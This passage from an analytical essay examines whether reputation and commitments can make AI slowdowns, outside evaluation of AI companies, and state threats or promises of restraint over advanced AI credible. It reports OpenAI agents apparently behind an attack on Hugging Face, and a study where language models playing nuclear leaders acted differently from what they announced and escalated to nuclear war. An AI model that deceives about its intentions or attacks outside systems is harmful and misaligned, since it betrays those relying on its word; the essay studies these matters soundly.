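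Each pause followed an incident or a failed test. A company with no special interest in safety might also have stopped, because another attack could bring lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI is committed to safety. If a committed company would pause after such an incident 95% of the time and an uncommitted one 70% of the time, seeing a pause raises the rival's estimate only to about 37%. If an uncommitted company would pause 20% of the time, seeing a pause would raise the estimate to 67%.

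Mercer's theory also predicts a small effect, because rivals welcome a competitor's pause and so would attribute it to circumstances. They might well be right, given what had just happened.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most informative of the four pauses because OpenAI had planned to sell the model, and Google announced a new model, Argon, two days after the news came out. But withholding a model from the public does not necessarily slow development. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release new capabilities. A company may still be able to use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and outsiders could not tell from the lack of a release whether it was doing so.

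These pauses are evidence that the companies will stop to deal with their own accidents, but none of them carried out an agreement with a rival. A coordinated slowdown would require the companies to hold back even when their own models seemed to be working well. Stronger evidence would be a company that slowed down on an agreed date, without an accident to explain it, while a competitor was catching up.

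### Whether reputation secures disclosure

A slowdown would depend on companies admitting when something had gone wrong. A company that wants governments to trust it has good reason to report a breach promptly, but concern for its reputation evidently did not stop OpenAI from giving Australia late notice of a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

This need not mean that OpenAI was hiding something, since a company may take time to find out what happened. But concern for its reputation cannot make a company report what it has not noticed. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

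When a company does know about an incident, its incentive to disclose it depends on the chance that somebody else will find out. Suppose a discovered cover-up would damage its reputation three times as much as prompt disclosure. A company that cares only about its reputation would keep quiet unless it thought the chance of discovery was above one third. Reputation therefore works worst for the incidents that outsiders are least able to detect, which are the ones where they most need the company to be honest. A legal duty to report, or an outsider with access to the records, would give the company less choice about whether to disclose.

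### How outside checks can replace trust

In the assurance game, a company that slows down alone gets a payoff of 0 because its rival secretly gains ground. If outside evaluators working at the rival would quickly expose the cheating, the company could speed up again before it lost much. Suppose this raises its payoff to 0.8. It should then agree to slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will keep the promise is more than one in six. Without the evaluators, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Outside checks would therefore make an agreement possible between companies that distrust each other.

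In the prisoner's dilemma, detection deters cheating only if a penalty or the other companies' response lowers the cheater's reward from 4 to below 3. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix the problems they find. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators, though requiring evaluators would not in itself require companies to slow down.

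Anthropic began to keep its own evaluator pledge within about five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction.

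These terms address a weakness that Amodei had acknowledged in September. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he said "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who can read internal records is much harder to mislead by omission.

But METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Mowshowitz concluded in December that neither company was giving the full access it had promised. He did not accuse them of bad faith, and thought that even a well-meaning company would find full access expensive and annoying to provide. The conflict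 between secrecy and outside checks would probably be worse in a slowdown than in a safety review, because information about how a company trains its models may be both a trade secret and evidence of how fast it is moving.

Six people also cannot read everything. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with decades of practice behind them. If evaluators reviewed a random fifth of a company's decisions, they would have a 20% chance of catching a single violation, but a 67% chance of catching at least one of five. So they are more likely to notice a company that keeps breaking its limits than one that breaks them once, at an important moment.

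Even a larger team of evaluators could establish only what a company is doing now, not whether it will stick to a slowdown next year if a rival pulls ahead. The team also could not check companies that do not admit it, and no Chinese developer has signed the accord. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the enormous computing infrastructure behind advanced AI complicates any attempt to monitor or enforce a slowdown.

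Evaluators also cannot certify that a model is safe if nobody knows how to tell. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, calls this a scientific problem rather than one of effort or resources. An evaluator could confirm that a company had followed every agreed procedure without knowing whether the procedures were good enough.

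### Distrust as an obstacle

Olson argued in September that the main barrier to quick action was that few people trusted either the AI companies or the safety advocates close to them. Embedded evaluators do not fully solve this, because people must then trust the evaluators. Olson reports that METR has financial and personal ties to Anthropic that industry sceptics consider unacceptable, and the companies choose who evaluates them. Musk's proposal that rival companies, including Chinese ones, should test each other's models would avoid that problem, since rivals have a strong incentive to look for faults, but they would also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults and steal ideas.

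Distrust inside the companies is stronger evidence, because employees have access to information that outsiders lack. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for more than three years and overseen safety reports on 12 major releases. He wrote that he agreed with others who had recently left that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and his complaint was about carelessness, not broken promises to competitors.

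It is harder to show that distrust has prevented an agreement. Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to win, and might have done so even if he had trusted every company. Many businesses use cheap Chinese models and would resist a slowdown that led to restrictions on those models.

Some of what Olson calls distrust would also remain even if the companies proved their good faith. The technology investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, but objected to his plans because "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence". A better reputation for keeping promises would not answer that objection and might strengthen it, because Baker is worried about how much power the companies would have if everyone trusted them.

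## Threats and promises of restraint between states over advanced AI

A slowdown would require states to trust each other while they are still fairly evenly matched in AI. Other proposals cover threats or promises states could make if one of them seemed about to pull far ahead. No government has adopted any of these proposals, and the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, so no state has a record of carrying out such a threat or keeping such a promise. The evidence consists of theory, survey experiments and simulations.

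### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

The best-known threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate the others through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert operations to spoil a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres.

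In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) against its critics. They argue that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, MAIM would make an existing danger more predictable. The original proposal therefore includes escalation ladders that each side communicates in advance, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside those centres.

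A threat to sabotage another state's AI project deters that state only if it believes several conditions are met. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), there must be clear red lines that other states can monitor, and the state making the threat must have both the ability and the will to carry it out. A reputation for resolve affects only the belief about will. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival would notice its project, a 70% chance that sabotage would work and a 50% chance that the rival would attempt it. It then faces a 21% chance of losing the project. If the rival's reputation raised the 50% to 90%, the overall chance would rise to only about 38%.

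Critics doubt that the other conditions would hold. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. A state might miss the decisive advance, or it might mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Such an attack would also undermine the assurance that states that hold back will be left alone.

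The states would also need to agree on what counts as going too far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* compares the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international ban on advanced AI development, which states would enforce by airstrike if necessary. That proposal assumes that outsiders can detect some level of progress and stop it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. If states set the threshold too low, they would have to attack ordinary commercial projects, and if they set it too high, the attack might come too late.

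As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains, MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Many experts, however, want to make sabotage harder. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists for *AI Security Priorities*, and the priority that ranked highest for importance was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

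*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if security improved enough to prevent covert sabotage and cyberattacks on an AI project, rival states would have to rely on threatening ballistic attacks, which would be highly unstable. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres has the same credibility problem as the Cold War threat to risk Los Angeles to defend Berlin.

### Whether an ordinary reputation would help

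A government's record in other crises may do little to make its threats over advanced AI believable if those crises involved weaker opponents. The American attacks on Iran showed that the United States would use force against a country whose nuclear programme it feared, but Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Chinese officials could reasonably treat the attacks as evidence of how the United States deals with weaker countries. They would learn little about whether it would accept the losses that a war with China could bring.

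The statistical evidence also gives little reason to expect a state's reputation from other disputes to carry over much to disputes about restraint in advanced AI. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that retreats mattered most for later disputes about the same kind of issue, and no two states have yet had a dispute about restraint in advanced AI.

Press's theory supports the threat better than reputation does, because a government that believed its survival was at stake would have a strong reason to attack, whatever it had done before. But the government running the AI project might also think its survival depended on finishing first. It would then be like a challenger in the chain-store game that wants the prize so badly that no reputation can deter it.

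States might still build a relevant reputation over time. A government could ruin a rival's minor project to show that it would do the same to a major one, provided it could repeat the sabotage. But covert sabotage is badly suited to this because the victim might blame a technical fault, and other states might never hear about it. To gain a reputation, the saboteur would have to make its responsibility known, which would put the victim under more pressure to retaliate.

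### Promising not to exploit a lead

Hendrycks and Khoja write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Patell and Guest (2026) quote this line in *Demonstrating Restraint* and ask whether a leading state could earn some of this trust.

Patell and Guest imagine that the United States gets far ahead in AI and gains a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get what it wants in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. It could then threaten the survival of other states, which they call "trampling". A rival that feared this might start a war to prevent it. They stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible, but a rival that wrongly believed it was possible could still start a war.

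A rival might also doubt that the US government and American AI companies are really separate. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, repeatedly connected the company's abilities to American state power. A company's promise might therefore do little to reassure Beijing unless the government made one too.

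Patell and Guest consider four types of costly signal, which differ in when the state pays and whether the payment depends on how it behaves later:

| Signal | When the state pays | Does its later behaviour matter? | Possible use to show restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to respect other states' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Money spent on making AI systems reliably follow rules |
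| Instalment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continued spending on the same work |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a later refund | Yes, it gets the refund only if it keeps its word | Valuable assets left with a third party |

Sunk costs and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint. They can signal resolve because a resolved government will accept higher costs than a bluffer, but an aggressive government will accept higher costs than a restrained one to appear restrained. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to either kind of government, and dominating its rivals afterwards is worth another 100 to an aggressive one. The restrained government would spend up to 50 to reassure its rivals, and the aggressive one would spend up to 150, so it would match anything the restrained one spent.

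Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because a state that breaks its promise suffers a loss. Patell and Guest see two problems with them. First, a loss that seems large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made enormously rich and powerful (the power shift problem). Second, intentions change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones (the type shift problem). A rival could believe that an American president was sincere and still fear what that president, or the next one, would do with overwhelming power.

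Concern for its reputation may not be enough to make a state keep its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it. Other states can punish a broken promise only if the state that broke it still needs something from them. Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive advantage might "outgrow the international system entirely", and would then have little to fear from a bad reputation.

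The same problem arises at the end of the chain-store game, when the defender has nobody left to impress. A state that expects to stop needing others is approaching its own last round. Its earlier restraint reveals as little as an early fight does in the game, because an aggressive state would show the same restraint while it still needed trade and allies and could not survive an attack. Unlike in the game, other states may attack before the last round if they see it coming.

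Uncertainty makes the problem less severe. In the chain-store game everyone knows which round is the last, but no government can be sure that it will ever be able to do without the others. Patell and Guest also think that even a dominant state would lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of prospering peacefully. And rivals need only enough reassurance to prefer peace to an extremely dangerous war. If a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first and a 30% chance that it would then trample others, the overall chance of being trampled is 6%. Measures that halved the 30% would lower the overall chance to 3%, which might be enough.

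Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds assets until someone meets agreed conditions. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could benefit from the chips without getting them back, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. But the chips would have to be valuable enough to matter to a dominant state, and that state might be able to take them back by force. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

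They also suggest less drastic measures. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, or give Congress more control over the use of force. An earlier war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack using weapons developed with AI might end much sooner and involve no soldiers. New restrictions on such weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States was about to build them.

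A foreclosure guarantee would be more ambitious, making trampling extremely difficult or impossible. For example, American AI systems might lack the necessary capabilities or refuse to help with an attack. If rivals were certain of this, they would not need to trust American intentions. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would also have to rule out secret, unrestricted systems. Even a restricted system might help invent a weapon or build an unrestricted successor.

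### Evidence on broken promises of peace

Researchers have studied what happens when states break promises of peace, but they have not tested a promise about decisive AI. In a survey experiment, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked Americans about a dispute between China and Japan over the Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu. China made a threat and promised peace if the United States conceded. Participants who learned that China had broken its commitments in a different dispute rated the new promise about 0.3 points less believable on a five-point scale.

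That is evidence of both formation and transfer, although the version with the broken commitments also made China's past behaviour more aggressive, so participants may have been reacting partly to the aggression. The researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of a country's record depended on its power. This is only slightly reassuring for Patell and Guest's proposal, because participants were considering an ordinary dispute, not one involving a state that no longer needed others.

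A later experiment, with 1,515 American adults in May 2024, tested the effect of a broken promise separately from the effect of aggression. Every participant read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up broke an earlier commitment, by China to a peaceful rise or by Japan to military restraint. Participants then said how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

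| Country | Effect on average belief (scale of 1 to 4) | Effect on the share likely to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.40 lower | 18 percentage points lower |
| Japan | 0.16 lower | 5 points lower, not statistically significant |

The difference between the countries fits Mercer's theory, since Americans had more reason to welcome an ally's build-up than a rival's. It also suggests that if a state tried to reassure a rival, the rival would judge its lapses more harshly than those of an ally.

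Results were weaker when the researcher asked about support for the policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons on these measures showed a significant fall, and the falls were no larger for China than for Japan. Participants still wanted to cooperate on shared concerns with a country whose word they doubted. The evidence that a damaged reputation has consequences is therefore weaker than the evidence that it forms. Neither experiment tested whether fear of losing credibility would make a government keep its word.

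### Letting a machine carry out the threat

Threats of sabotage and promises of restraint both depend on what leaders will decide when the time comes. A government could try to avoid this problem by leaving the decision to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether this would make nuclear threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. That risk would not stop a computer from launching unless it was programmed to take the risk into account.

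The Soviet Union built something close to this. Its Dead Hand system used sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker, who still had to make the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz set their experiments in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected the NATO response. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

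In the first study, which surveyed 800 members of the British public, participants who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also more reluctant to fight, with 20% strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. But overall support for crossing it was between 42% and 47% in the two groups, so the automated threat did not deter many participants.

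The second study, with about 1,060 members of the public, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third gave the same wording to 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz report that all three studies gave some evidence that automation makes threats more credible or more effective, but describe the results as somewhat inconsistent.

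These participants knew that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its rival of that, and also that nobody would switch the system off at the last moment. With automation, the rival therefore has to judge whether a leader has really given up control, rather than whether the leader is willing to start a nuclear war. The rival might not believe a government with a reputation for bluffing on either point.

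Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass the warning on. An automated system might have launched missiles in response. People may also trust a machine too much to question it, or have too little time to correct its mistake, and an enemy might hack the system.

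Automating the threat in MAIM would make false alarms even harder to avoid. Arnold thinks governments would struggle to identify a bid for dominance through AI, which is harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion. Patell and Guest discuss machines that would enforce restraint instead. One would destroy or lock important American assets if it detected an American first strike. Others would be weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. All of these machines would have to distinguish attack from defence correctly, and a rival would have to be able to check that they worked.

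### Choosing a signal in advance

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, propose a much less drastic commitment. In their model, a defender does not yet know how much it will care about a future dispute. It commits in advance to what costly action it will take if it turns out to be resolute, and what it will do if not, but it remains free to fight or back down when challenged.

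The rule lets a resolved defender prove its resolve while giving up much less. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 100 to an unresolved defender, and convincing proof of resolve would deter 40% of challengers. An unresolved defender would gain 40 on average by passing itself off as resolved, so without a rule, a resolved defender must give up at least 40 to distinguish itself. If a binding rule prevents an unresolved defender from copying the signal, a resolved defender can distinguish itself with any visible action, even one that means giving up only 1.

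The cheapest rule can even reverse the usual meaning of a signal. If the defender is 80% likely to be resolved, a rule that makes the resolved defender spend 1 has an expected cost of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a rule that makes the unresolved defender spend 1. Under the second rule, challengers who know the rule will see a military exercise as a sign of weakness and its absence as a sign of resolve.

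A government that lacks resolve would be strongly tempted to cancel that exercise. The model assumes that it can't, because a law or an algorithm controls the signal. Sawada and colleagues point to existing plans that link military alerts to levels of threat. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would notice any reduction in American readiness, though staying on alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. But such plans leave leaders considerable discretion. Anthropic was free to revise its scaling policy, and a law or algorithm that controls the signal works only if observers believe the government can't revise it.

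In the model, a greater capacity to create audience costs can also hurt a defender. Suppose a public threat deters half of all challengers, and the territory is again worth 100 to an unresolved defender. If the largest penalty the defender can create for backing down is 10, a bluff is worth 45 on average (half of 100 minus half of 10). If the largest penalty is 20, the bluff is worth 40. That is still better than staying silent, which would reveal weakness and invite a challenge, so resolved and unresolved defenders both keep making the threat. Challengers learn nothing more from it, and the only change is that the bluffer loses more when a challenger calls the bluff.

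A resolved defender expects to fight, so it loses nothing by making the strongest threat available instead of a weaker one. An unresolved defender has to copy that threat to avoid looking weak. In this example, a larger penalty helps only above 100, when some unresolved defenders stop bluffing and the threat becomes more informative. Very large audience costs are better for the defender than any alternative in the model, but they can also make war more likely, because they may commit an unresolved government to fighting a challenger that nothing could deter.

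When leaders can create only small audience costs, the advance rule gives the defender a better outcome with a lower chance of war. This result comes from a mathematical model of a simplified crisis with two kinds of defender, and nobody has tested it on governments. An algorithm would also need a way to measure how much a government cares about a dispute, which the government itself may not know.

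### Language models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The program kept a record of the opponent's behaviour that gave recent moves more weight but preserved major betrayals.

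The models' written assessments relied heavily on that record. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but it often went further than it had announced once the crisis became nuclear. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of them. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight.

Opponents that relied on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint did badly in some of these games. In one, Claude was winning with two turns left and interpreted an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another, Gemini predicted a conventional attack after 18 turns in which GPT-5.2 had mostly held back. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war.

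This example shows all three links, since the models formed an expectation, carried it into a later turn and acted on it. The expectation was wrong because a losing player had different incentives near the end. Patell and Guest worry about a similar mistake in AI competition, where a state's restraint now may be a poor guide to what it would do after a large shift in power.

The simulations are weak evidence about human leaders. Payne's instructions required the models to assess their opponents' credibility, so we can't tell whether they would have considered it otherwise. Deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other features. There were few games, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its choice. The models also never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing.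 Human leaders sometimes do, as Khrushchev did over Cuba, so the simulations lack the examples of backing down that observers would normally learn from.
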